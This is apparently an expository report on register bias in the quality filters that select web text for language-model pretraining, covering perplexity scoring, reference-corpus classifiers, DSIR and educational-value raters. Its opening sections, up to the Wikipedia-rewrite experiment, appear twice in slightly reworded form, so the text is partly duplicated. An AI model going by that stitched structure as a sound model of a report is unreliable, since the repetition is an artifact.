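# Register bias from combining filters that reward resemblance to a reference corpus

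## Why web text is filtered, and what register means

A large language model acquires its basic command of language by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web, and developers discard most of what they collect before training begins. Much of what they discard is duplicates, spam and broken pages. In the last step, they rank the remaining pages by how closely they resemble text the developers already trust, such as Wikipedia, books, news or curated answers to questions, and favor the highest-ranked pages. Several such rankings now exist, and some developers use more than one at once. Register bias occurs if this process removes sound, useful pages because they do not read like the trusted text.

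### From crawl to corpus

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has been growing since 2007. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), two weeks of crawling that month collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Little of this is prose. The raw pages take up 84.78 tebibytes when compressed, while the compressed text-only version takes up 5.84, and even the text is full of menus, cookie warnings, contact details and copies of other pages. In *CCNet* (2019), which describes a pipeline that many later projects reused, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues found that duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a snapshot.

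Training on such material can make a model worse, perhaps because hardly anyone wants a model to produce it, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, point out. They also name the opposite danger, which is that a developer who filters too hard has too little left to train on. Between those two worries most pipelines have settled on roughly the same steps:

1. Software extracts the readable text from the code of each page. Penedo and colleagues found that Common Crawl's own text files keep too many menus, and that models did better on text extracted afresh from the raw pages.
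2. A small classifier identifies the language. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens (the words and word pieces that models read), kept only English pages and so lost 61.7% of their data by size.
3. Hand-written rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, along with known spam phrases. One common rule drops every line that lacks closing punctuation, and Penedo and colleagues measured its cost at around 30% of all tokens.
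4. Deduplication removes exact copies, then near-copies.
5. A model scores what is left for quality, and the developers keep the high scorers or show them to the language model more often.

The order can vary. Wenzek and colleagues deduplicate before they identify languages, because English cookie warnings on foreign pages were misleading the language classifier.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of documents left after each stage of filtering. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents. Rules and language identification reduced these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication reduced them to 9.7 billion, so 96% were removed before any quality score was used. The developers then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality score, and about 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final training mix. Because the documents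 being scored were mostly readable text, it matters how the score defines quality.

The earlier steps could affect style too, but Soldaini and colleagues have some evidence that the punctuation rule does not remove informal writing in bulk, even though people often leave the full stop off a chat message. They applied that rule together with a larger set of rules, then sorted the surviving pages into three bands by likeness to Wikipedia. The proportion of pages in each band had not changed. Three bands make a coarse test, and likeness to Wikipedia is only one aspect of style, but the result is a reason to look for register bias mainly in the model-based scores.

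### The appeal of a reference corpus

Looking at every page of the August crawl for one second each, without stopping, would take about 68 years, so nobody can label text at that scale by hand. Developers can instead choose a body of text they already consider good, called the reference corpus, and use software to find more like it. A filter that scores pages by their resemblance to the reference corpus is called a reference-similarity filter.

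*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3 by similarity to a set of reference corpora and cut it from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The references were Wikipedia, books, and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI also added reference text directly to the training data. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered crawl. Wikipedia therefore shaped the training data both as part of it and as a standard for filtering the crawl.

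The method takes little compute and works in other languages. Wenzek and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages and used perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a page, as the quality score. They split the pages of each language into three equal parts, *head*, *middle* and *tail*, with the most Wikipedia-like pages in the head. English word representations learned from the head scored 77.9 on a standard test of analogies, against 62.0 for those learned from the tail.

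Later filters have moved away from the encyclopedia as a reference corpus. The filter in *DataComp-LM* (2024), an influential comparison of ways to select data, was trained on a set of instructions with model answers and on ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It keeps the top 10% of documents. *Olmo 3* adds chatbot conversations to the same two sources. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues instead had a language model rate sample pages for their usefulness in teaching, then trained a smaller model, an educational-value classifier, to reproduce the ratings. That filter has no reference corpus in the strict sense, and whether it still favors the same prose is an empirical question.

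These filters can be built without defining quality. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) observe in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that the GPT-3 and CCNet papers both describe text or sources as high-quality and cite Wikipedia as an example, without explaining what the term means. Soldaini and colleagues call "quality filter" a poor name because readers might think it refers to how informative or comprehensive a text is.

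### One piece of news, three registers

For Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, a register is a variety of language that belongs to a particular situation of use. To describe one, a linguist sets out the situation, then the words and structures that are common in it, and then why the situation calls for them. An invented piece of local news makes this concrete. An encyclopedia might put it this way:

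> On 3 March the town council closed the Mill Lane footbridge after an inspection revealed cracks in two of its six supports; repairs will take about eight months.

A resident posts it on the town forum:

> heads up, council shut the mill lane footbridge on 3 march!! inspection found cracks in 2 of the 6 supports. about 8 months to fix so you'll need another way round

Someone else leaves a voice message, and a phone transcribes it:

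> hi it's me um so you know the footbridge the Mill Lane one yeah the council closed it on the third of March they did an inspection and there's cracks in in two of the supports there's six so two of the six and it's gonna be like about eight months before they've fixed it

All three texts give the same facts about who closed what, when, why and for how long, but the wording differs because the circumstances do. The encyclopedia writer addresses nobody in particular and has time to combine cause and consequence in one sentence. The forum poster is warning people who use the bridge, so the post uses "you'll". The speaker composes aloud and cannot go back, which explains the "um" and the repetition; neither makes it a bad voice message. Biber and Conrad similarly explain that "I", "we", "you" and questions are frequent in conversation because two people are talking to each other.

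In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted a large English web crawl by register with an automatic classifier. They counted about 695 billion tokens of informational description (wikis, information sites), 545 billion of narrative, 416 billion of opinion (which includes religious sermons), and 314 billion of forum discussion. Interviews and speeches came to only 32 billion. They used a lightly cleaned version of the crawl because cleaning might affect some registers more than others. They note that language technologists often say "genre" where linguists say "register".

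### What register is not

It is easy to run register together with topic, dialect, correctness or truth, and a filter that works from wording can do so too.

A text's topic is what it is about, and the three bridge texts have the same topic. In practice, the same words convey both topic and register. Wenzek and colleagues found two kinds of valid text in the tail: blog comments that read like speech, and specialized forums full of jargon. The comments are there because of their register and the forums largely because of their topic, but the score reflects only that their vocabulary is far from Wikipedia's. Because some of that text could be useful, they deleted nothing based on the score.

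Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested something like the bridge example on 100,000 web documents. They had a language model rewrite each document in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and scored both versions with three educational-value classifiers. All three scored the rewrites higher on average. On FineWeb-Edu's classifier, whose scale runs from 0 to 5, the mean rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of documents rose from below a typical cutoff to above it. I would not attribute the whole rise to register, if only because a rewrite also removes stray menu text and fixes bad grammar, and the rewriting model will have made mistakes.

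## Why web text is filtered, and what register means

A large language model acquires its basic command of language by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web, and developers discard most of what they collect before training begins. Much of what they discard is duplicates, spam and broken pages. In the last step, they rank the remaining pages by how closely each resembles text they already trust, such as Wikipedia, books, news or curated answers to questions, and favor the top of the ranking. Several such rankings now exist, and some developers use more than one at once. Register bias results if this filtering removes sound, useful pages because they do not read like the trusted text.

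### From crawl to corpus

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that dates back to 2007. Two weeks of crawling in August 2026 collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Little of this is prose, since the raw pages take up 84.78 tebibytes compressed and the text-only version takes up 5.84, and even the text is full of menus, cookie warnings, contact details and copies of other pages. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), whose *CCNet* pipeline many later projects reused, found that duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a snapshot.

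Training on such material can make a model worse, perhaps because hardly anyone wants a model to produce it, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, point out. They also name the opposite danger, which is that a developer who filters too hard has too little left to train on. Between those two worries most pipelines have settled on roughly the same steps:

1. Software extracts the readable text from the code of each page. Penedo and colleagues found that Common Crawl's own text files keep too many menus, and that models did better on text taken afresh from the raw pages.
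2. A small classifier identifies the language. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens (the words and word pieces that models read), kept only English pages and so lost 61.7% of their data by size.
3. Hand-written rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, along with known spam phrases. One common rule drops every line that lacks closing punctuation, and Penedo and colleagues measured its cost at around 30% of all tokens.
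4. Deduplication removes exact copies, then near-copies.
5. A model scores what is left for quality, and the developers keep the high scorers or show them to the language model more often.

The order can vary. Wenzek and colleagues deduplicate before they identify languages, because English cookie warnings on foreign pages were misleading the language classifier.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the document count at each stage. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents. Rules and language identification left 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. They then sorted these by topic and quality score, and about 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final training mix. So 96% of the documents were removed before any quality score was used. The remaining text was mostly readable, so it matters how the score defines quality.

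The earlier steps could affect style too, but Soldaini and colleagues have some evidence that the punctuation rule does not remove informal writing in bulk, even though people often leave the full stop off a chat message. They applied that rule together with a larger set of rules, sorted the surviving pages into three bands by likeness to Wikipedia, and found that the proportions had not changed. Three bands make a coarse test, and likeness to Wikipedia is only one aspect of style, but the result is a reason to look for register bias mainly in the model-based scores.

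### The appeal of a reference corpus

A person looking at one page per second, without sleeping, would need about 68 years to get through the August crawl, so nobody can label text at that scale by hand. Developers can instead choose a body of text they already consider good and use software to find more like it. The trusted text is the reference corpus, and a filter that scores pages by their resemblance to it is a reference-similarity filter.

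*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3 by similarity to a set of reference corpora, cutting 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The references were Wikipedia, books, and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI also added reference text to the training mix. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl. Wikipedia therefore shaped the corpus both as training text and as part of the standard for filtering the crawl.

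The method takes little computation and works in other languages. Wenzek and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages and used perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a page, as the quality score. They split the pages of each language into three equal parts, *head*, *middle* and *tail*, with the most Wikipedia-like pages in the head. English word representations learned from the head scored 77.9 on a standard test of analogies, against 62.0 for those learned from the tail.

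Some later filters use reference corpora other than the encyclopedia. The filter in *DataComp-LM* (2024), a comparison of ways to select training data, was trained on instructions with model answers and on ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It keeps the top 10% of documents. *Olmo 3* adds chatbot conversations to the same two sources. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a language model rate sample pages for their usefulness in teaching, then trained a smaller model, an educational-value classifier, to reproduce the ratings. That filter has no reference corpus in the strict sense, but whether its scores favor the same prose anyway is an empirical question.

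Developers can build a quality filter without defining quality. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) observe in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that the GPT-3 and CCNet papers both give Wikipedia as an example of high-quality text or sources without explaining what they mean by the term. Soldaini and colleagues call "quality filter" a poor name because readers may think it refers to how informative or comprehensive a text is.

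### One piece of news, three registers

For Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, a register is a variety of language that belongs to a particular situation of use. To describe one, a linguist sets out the situation, then the words and structures that are common in it, and then why the situation calls for them. An invented piece of local news makes this concrete. An encyclopedia might put it this way:

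> On 3 March the town council closed the Mill Lane footbridge after an inspection revealed cracks in two of its six supports; repairs will take about eight months.

A resident posts it on the town forum:

> heads up, council shut the mill lane footbridge on 3 march!! inspection found cracks in 2 of the 6 supports. about 8 months to fix so you'll need another way round

Someone else leaves a voice message, and a phone transcribes it:

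> hi it's me um so you know the footbridge the Mill Lane one yeah the council closed it on the third of March they did an inspection and there's cracks in in two of the supports there's six so two of the six and it's gonna be like about eight months before they've fixed it

Each version gives the same facts about who closed what, when, why and for how long, but the wording differs because the circumstances do. An encyclopedia writer addresses nobody in particular and has time to fit cause and consequence into one sentence. The forum poster writes "you'll" because the post is a warning to people who use the bridge. The speaker composes aloud and cannot go back, so "um" and repetition are normal even in a competent voice message. Biber and Conrad similarly explain that "I", "we", "you" and questions are frequent in conversation because people are talking to each other.

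The web contains a lot of text in most registers. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used a large English web crawl with automatic register labels. It contained about 695 billion tokens of informational description (wikis, information sites), 545 billion of narrative, 416 billion of opinion (including religious sermons), and 314 billion of forum discussion. Interviews and speeches made up only 32 billion. Myntti and colleagues chose a lightly cleaned version of the crawl because cleaning might affect some registers more than others. They also note that language technologists more often say "genre" where linguists say "register".

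### What register is not

It is easy to run register together with topic, dialect, correctness or truth, and a filter that works from wording can do so too.

Topic is what a text is about, and the three bridge texts share one. In practice, the same words indicate both topic and register. Wenzek and colleagues found two kinds of valid text in the tail: blog comments that read like speech, and specialized forums full of jargon. The comments are there because of their register and the forums largely because of their topic, but the score reflects only how far their vocabulary is from Wikipedia's. Because some of that text could be useful, the researchers deleted nothing based on the score.

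In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested something like the bridge example on 100,000 web documents. They had a language model rewrite each document in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and scored both versions with three educational-value classifiers. The rewrites scored higher on average on all three. On FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which uses a scale from 0 to 5, the mean rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of documents passed a typical cutoff only after being rewritten. Register may not account for the whole rise, because a rewrite can also remove stray menu text and fix bad grammar, and the rewriting model will have made mistakes.

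A dialect is the form of a language used by a group of speakers, such as a region, a class or an ethnic community. A Glaswegian and a Texan who each leave a voice message about the bridge can use the same register but different dialects. Register and dialect are harder to separate in web data, because people probably write in dialect most freely in casual registers. A filter that lowers the score of casual writing will therefore tend to lower the score of writing in dialect too.

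Register is also different from correctness. A spelling mistake in the encyclopedia sentence would leave it encyclopedic. Some scoring schemes still combine the two. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of English-French models, puts correct language and suitability for the audience under a single heading in its quality criteria.

Changing "two" to "five" in the encyclopedia sentence makes it false without changing its register. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and found that its scores did not correspond to factuality ratings of news sources.

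### Stacking, and a claim in three parts

Stacking means using two or more filters on the same pool of documents, whether the developers add up the scores, apply the filters in sequence or keep whatever any one of them rates highly. For example, the French web pages in *Gaperon* already had head, middle or tail labels from a perplexity score, and the developers added a low, medium or high label from a quality classifier. They kept three of the nine combinations (head-high, head-medium and middle-high), so they dropped every page in the tail, whatever its classifier label. *Olmo 3* puts its web text through many steps, but this is not stacking of this kind because it uses only one model-based quality score.

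This report examines three claims, namely that stacked filters count one notion of quality repeatedly, that this narrows style toward formal Anglophone prose, and that it determines whose writing counts as good. Each could be true or false separately, and they need different evidence.

Testing statistically for repeated counting requires several filters' scores for the same documents. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, reports that a quality classifier and a perplexity score agreed closely on which documents were high or low in quality, and treats this as a sign that such filtering works reliably. But the two scores would also agree if both were responding to formality. The overlap does little harm if both simply penalize spam, so a correlation needs to be accompanied by an explanation of what the scores have in common.

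Testing whether combined filters narrow the range of registers requires pass rates, the share of each register that survives. The combination and each of its member filters should be compared with the same amount of text kept, because two strict filters usually leave less text than one, and the effect of strictness could be mistaken for the effect of overlap. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested each classifier alone, so their experiment cannot settle this question. The description "Anglophone" is based for now on what the reference corpora contain. Gururangan and colleagues describe an Anglo-American perspective as dominant in English Wikipedia, and they found the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* among the top sources in an open replica of WebText. The text that passes the filters has to be measured separately.

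Whose writing counts as good depends partly on facts about who writes the reference corpora and whose pages pass the filter, and partly on values. Gururangan and colleagues found that their rebuilt filter gave higher scores to student newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. They also argue that nobody can assemble a corpus without adopting a language ideology, the linguists' term for often unspoken beliefs that some ways of using language are better or more proper than others. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), an introduction for general readers, likewise treats "better" training data as a matter of values and norms. If this view is right, measurement cannot establish that a filter is neutral, though it can show whose writing the filter disadvantages. This problem arises even with a single filter, and combining filters makes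 it worse only if they disadvantage the same writers.

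## How each filter turns resemblance into a score

Two filters can both use Wikipedia as the reference corpus and still rank the same pages differently, because they can measure resemblance in different ways. Whether combining them counts one property twice depends on how each filter computes its score. The simplest kind of filter measures how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts a page.

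### Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia

An n-gram model is a large table of probabilities for the next word, given the few words before it. Wenzek and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which predicts each word or word piece from the previous four, and took the counts from Wikipedia. For a sequence that never occurs there, the model falls back on shorter sequences, so no word gets a probability of zero. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one figure. If the N words of a text have the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

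> perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 100 means that the model did as badly, on average, as if it had been choosing among 100 equally likely words at every step. Here is the calculation for three short reports about a bridge, with invented probabilities:

| Text | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bridge was closed | 0.2, 0.01, 0.2, 0.025 | 10⁻⁵ | about 18 |
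| they've shut the bridge | 0.001, 0.005, 0.2, 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ | 100 |
| um they've shut the bridge | 0.0000001, then as above | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,000 |

The first two texts report the same event, but contractions and "shut" are rarer in an encyclopedia. The "um" adds no information about the bridge but multiplies the perplexity by ten. The effect is smaller in longer texts because the formula averages over words. In a message of 100 words with a perplexity of 100, one such "um" would raise the perplexity only to about 112. Length doesn't reduce the effect in this way for a transcript with an "um" in every sentence.

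CCNet computes the perplexity of each paragraph and uses two cutoffs to divide each language's pages into head, middle and tail. Wenzek and colleagues set the cutoffs separately for each language because raw perplexities are not comparable across languages. They trained their English model on about 45 times as much Wikipedia text as their Gujarati model, and they suspected that such differences in the amount of training text, more than differences in the quality of the web pages, explained why perplexities varied much more in some languages than in others.

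They judged perplexity a relatively good proxy for quality. Journalism and other well-written text fell in the head, and lists of keywords that the earlier steps had missed got high perplexities. But the tail also held the valid comments and forum posts described earlier, so they left it in the dataset and let users decide whether to remove it. Some users did. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model from its published description and kept only the head and the middle.

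The tail can also be much more than a third of the pages. In the second RedPajama dataset, which keeps all three parts, the tail contains 63.0 billion of the 87.5 billion English documents. Cutoffs carried over from an older snapshot would produce an imbalance like that. Whatever the cause, a developer who drops this tail on the assumption that it is the worst third will lose 72% of the documents.

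Very low perplexity can be a bad sign. Repetitive or templated text is easy to predict for a model that processes five word pieces at a time, and such a model cannot detect whether one paragraph follows from another. Perhaps for this reason, two of the filter settings that Weber and colleagues tested keep only pages with a Wikipedia perplexity above 30, and two others use only the middle part.

### A classifier compares two sources

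The GPT-3 filter is a logistic regression on word counts. According to the appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI trained it to distinguish a reference corpus of WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. Training gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more typical of the reference corpus and negative if it is more typical of the web. To score a page, the filter adds up the weights of the page's words and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The task is fairly easy, and when Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter, it correctly identified the source of about 92% of held-out documents.

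Some probability theory explains what this score measures. Suppose that half the training documents come from the reference corpus and half from the web. Let R(x) be the probability of drawing page x from the reference corpus, and W(x) the probability of drawing it from the web. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x came from the reference corpus is

> s(x) = R(x) / (R(x) + W(x))

A well-trained classifier approximates this chance. Rearranging the formula gives

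> log [s(x) / (1 − s(x))] = log R(x) − log W(x)

The score therefore rises with the ratio of the two probabilities, or densities. If the training set is not split evenly, the right-hand side shifts by a constant and the ranking stays the same. *The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis of quality classifiers on this identity.

In the same notation, the logarithm of perplexity is −log R(x) divided by the number of words, where R now stands for the n-gram model's estimate. W does not appear, so a page gets a good perplexity score by being typical of the reference corpus, whereas the classifier, as Nait Saada and colleagues put it, trades off closeness to the reference corpus against distance from the web.

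Three imaginary pages show how this can change a ranking. Suppose there were two n-gram models, one trained on Wikipedia and one on the web at large. Dividing the second perplexity by the first gives the ratio of R to W per word:

| Page | Perplexity, Wikipedia model | Perplexity, web model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of a company "founded in 1998 and based in Leeds" | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Description of a rare moss | 400 | 1,200 | 3 |
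| Transcribed voice message about a bridge | 1,000 | 250 | 0.25 |

The company profile has the lowest Wikipedia perplexity because its phrases are common in encyclopedias, but they are just as common on business websites, so its ratio is unremarkable. The moss description has the highest ratio because hardly anyone describes mosses outside reference works. Both filters use Wikipedia as their model of good writing, but a perplexity filter would rank the profile first and a classifier would rank the moss description first. Both would rank the voice message last. Two filters can therefore disagree about many pages, and correlate only modestly overall, but still lower the scores of the same casual pages.

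A real classifier learns whatever weights separate the two sets of documents, rather than computing R or W. Its only inputs are word counts, or counts of words and word pairs. This is a second reason its scores can differ from those of a 5-gram model, which responds to longer sequences.

Because the classifier compares its reference corpus with the web, it can also give low scores to parts of that corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier whose reference corpus was KnowledgePile, a collection of scientific blogs and papers. They sorted KnowledgePile's documents into ten groups by classifier score, and trained language models on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web crawl. As the selection became stricter, the models got better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth. The researchers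 regard this hidden filtering as mostly beneficial because they think the reference documents that most resemble the web are likely to be the poorer ones. That may be true of noise, but if a reference corpus contains some informal writing, that part is also likely to be the most web-like, so the classifier would give it lower scores.

### The cut and its noise

OpenAI did not simply keep the pages with the highest scores. For each page, the software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small numbers and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. The stated aim was to take mostly high-scoring documents but still include some unlike the reference corpus. In the version of the distribution that the code calls, the chance of keeping a page works out at

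> (2 − score)^(−α)

where α was 9. A page with a score of 1 always stays. At a score of 0.9 the chance is 42%, at 0.5 it is 2.6%, and at 0 it is 0.2%, or 1 in 512. The noise therefore rescues a few low-scoring pages, but a register that mostly scores below 0.5 will almost vanish.

The share of pages kept depends heavily on α, which developers can set for reasons unrelated to quality. *The Pile* (2021), an open collection of training text, copied the rule and reported how much of its Common Crawl sample would remain at each setting. At α = 9, OpenAI's setting, 6% would remain. The developers chose α = 3, which kept 24%, because that gave them the amount of text they needed. By the formula, a page with a score of 0 has a 1 in 8 chance of being kept at α = 3, 64 times its chance at α = 9.

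*AboutMe* (2024), which examines the effects of English data filters, lists similar classifiers used for The Pile, LLaMA, RedPajama and Google's PaLM, with various reference corpora. For LLaMA and RedPajama, the reference corpus was the web pages that Wikipedia articles cite, not the articles themselves. A cited page might be a news story or a government report, so this standard is broader than encyclopedia prose. To build RedPajama, Weber and colleagues took 38 million links from English Wikipedia, crawled 300,000 of the pages, and trained a classifier on single words. They dropped every document that scored below 0.25, a cutoff that brought their dataset to about the size of the original. The classifier scored only pages that had already passed the perplexity filter, so each page they kept had passed two filters based on Wikipedia.

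Developers working in languages other than English often have fewer reference corpora to choose from. For the quality scores published with the second RedPajama dataset, Weber and colleagues used Wikipedia, cited pages, books and an open copy of WebText as references for English, but only Wikipedia for German, French, Spanish and Italian.

### Drawing pages in proportion to the ratio

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, objected that the GPT-3 method offers no guarantee about the text it selects. Taking the highest scorers concentrates the selection on the most typical reference-like pages, and it is unclear how much random noise would restore the variety. Their alternative, DSIR, aims for a selection whose overall mix of words matches that of the reference corpus. It works in four steps:

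1. List all the single words and pairs of adjacent words on a page, and assign each to one of 10,000 numbered buckets.
2. Count how often each bucket occurs in the reference corpus and in the raw web text, and turn the counts into two sets of probabilities.
3. Give each page a weight, which is its probability under the reference counts divided by its probability under the web counts.
4. Draw pages at random, without replacement, with chances proportional to their weights.

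The weight in the third step is again the ratio of R to W. Xie and colleagues also tried computing it from the score s of a classifier like OpenAI's, as s / (1 − s), which is the rearranged formula above without the logarithm. DSIR uses both densities, although Nait Saada and colleagues describe importance sampling as ranking pages by R alone. DSIR differs from a classifier filter mainly in the last step, where random drawing gives a middling page a chance in proportion to its weight, while a strict cutoff would give it none.

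DSIR favors short documents. The logarithm of a page's weight is a sum with one term for every word and word pair, and the average term over raw web text is negative because the web differs from the reference corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which uses DSIR as a baseline, points out that a typical page's score therefore falls as the page gets longer. If the average term is −0.01, a page with 100 terms has a log weight of −1 and a page with 1,000 has −10, so the longer page is about 8,000 times less likely to be drawn, even though both are written in the same way. Xie and colleagues would not have seen this in their main experiments, where every example was 256 tokens long. Averaging the terms instead of adding them reduces the problem, and *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* tests that version too.

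### From encyclopedia to explanation

The classifier in *DataComp-LM*, usually called the DCLM classifier, works on the same principle as OpenAI's but uses different examples of good text. It uses fastText, a small, fast program that classifies text by its words and word pairs. The developers trained it on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. Of the positive examples, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers that Nait Saada and colleagues list as GPT-4 output. The other 100,000 came from the Reddit forum ELI5.

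Reddit users' votes helped select the forum examples. Each example consists of a question and its top-voted answer, or the longest of the top answers if there was a tie. The question needed a score of at least 0, the answer needed at least 5, and there had to be at least three comments. So the reference corpus partly reflects what Reddit users like, as WebText did for GPT-3.

It also has a different register from Wikipedia. Someone asks a question and someone else answers, often addressing the person directly, which encyclopedia writers avoid. The voice message about the bridge might still score badly, and so might a sermon or an argument between football fans, because none of them explains anything in reply to a question. The DCLM classifier measures resemblance to conversational explanation, a fairly narrow part of conversation. Since a language model wrote half the reference corpus, the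 classifier also measures resemblance to how such a model answers.

The choice of negative examples matters as much, because W is half of the ratio. OpenAI used unfiltered pages, so any sign of junk helped its classifier tell the two sources apart. The DCLM developers took their negative examples from a web corpus that had already been filtered with cleaning rules. They suspected that the corpus's text extraction tool also helped, because it removes more of the menus and other repeated material that a classifier might otherwise learn to recognize instead of the writing. With less junk in the negative examples, the classifier has to rely more on topic and style to separate the two sets. This may make it better than OpenAI's at judging clean pages but also more sensitive to register, though the design alone isn't enough to establish either effect.

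For FineWeb-Edu's educational-value classifier, Penedo and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to award each of about 460,000 web pages up to five points for usefulness in school teaching. They specified primary and grade school because the model might otherwise have favored technical material such as scientific abstracts.

Running Llama 3 on the whole web was too expensive, so they then trained a cheaper classifier to imitate its ratings. An existing model turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and they fitted a linear formula to predict the rating from those numbers. FineWeb-Edu kept the pages whose predicted rating rounded to 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. On 50,000 held-out test pages, the classifier scored 82% on F1, a measure that combines missed pages with wrongly accepted ones.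 The test treated Llama 3's ratings as the truth, so it measures how closely the classifier matches Llama 3 but not whether a teacher would agree with the ratings.

Resemblance affects the score at two stages. The instructions describe a page that earns the third or fourth point as similar to part of a textbook or tutorial, and three of the five criteria mention writing style. The fourth point, for example, requires a "clear and consistent writing style". A rater that follows these instructions will compare pages with its own idea of a textbook. The model that imitates the rater then gives high scores to pages whose embeddings resemble those of highly rated pages. Textbook prose therefore functions much as a reference corpus would.

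Both filters favor explanation, but they select largely different websites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), Nvidia's report on a training corpus, found that only 368 web domains were among the top 1,000 for both the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers.

### Which filters are still in use

The clearest examples from 2026 involve educational-value ratings. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an open language model, lists FineWeb-Edu among its training data. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies the FineWeb-Edu recipe to German. The researchers had a newer Llama model rate 500,000 pages for educational quality, using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, and for coherence and information value, using their own instructions. They then trained a separate classifier for each property. Because one language model supplied all the ratings and all the classifiers use the same type of embedding model, the three scores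 may be less independent than their names suggest.

A year earlier, *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) translated the instructions for a Portuguese version and used GPT-4o to do the rating. It avoided asking for overall text quality because early tests suggested that the idea is too vague for a language model to rate consistently. "Educational" is more specific and so probably easier to rate, but it leaves out good text that was never meant to teach.

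This report's recent examples of the other filters date from 2025. The classifier in *Olmo 3* is closely related to DCLM's, and the French web pages in *Gaperon* had perplexity labels like CCNet's. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* uses DSIR as a baseline. These examples show that the filters have lasted, but they are little evidence of how common each one is. Weber and colleagues complain that most reports on leading models give few details about training data, and open projects may not be typical of closed ones.

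### Four properties in one number

Each of these scores depends on at least four properties of a page: its cleanliness, topic, length and register. The filters weight these properties differently, and a developer cannot tell from the final score alone how much each one contributed.

Developers most want to measure cleanliness, but a filter sometimes measures formatting instead. Before testing Wikipedia as a reference corpus, the DCLM developers deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", at least one of which appears in 90% of articles. Otherwise, the classifier could have recognized an encyclopedia article by its headings, regardless of its prose.

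Topic has a large effect on which pages the FineWeb-Edu filter keeps. Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from before the filter with 50,000 from after it. The filtered sample had more pages on education, history and culture, and fewer on business, entertainment and travel. Some of this shift is intentional, since the filter is supposed to find teaching material. But the shift can also change the mix of registers, because people tend to write about films and holidays in reviews and personal stories, and about history in expository prose.

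Length affects the scores in different directions. DSIR favors short pages, whereas in the second RedPajama dataset, documents in the perplexity tail average about 850 tokens, against roughly 1,500 in the head and middle. Length is also a clue to whether a document comes from a reference corpus. In the test set that Gururangan and colleagues used for their copy of the GPT-3 filter, 30 million words of reference text made up 33,000 documents, while the same amount of web text made up 72,000, so the average reference document was more than twice as long. A classifier that adds up a weight for every word gives a long page a more extreme total than a short one with the same mix of words. fastText averages over the words instead, which weakens this effect.

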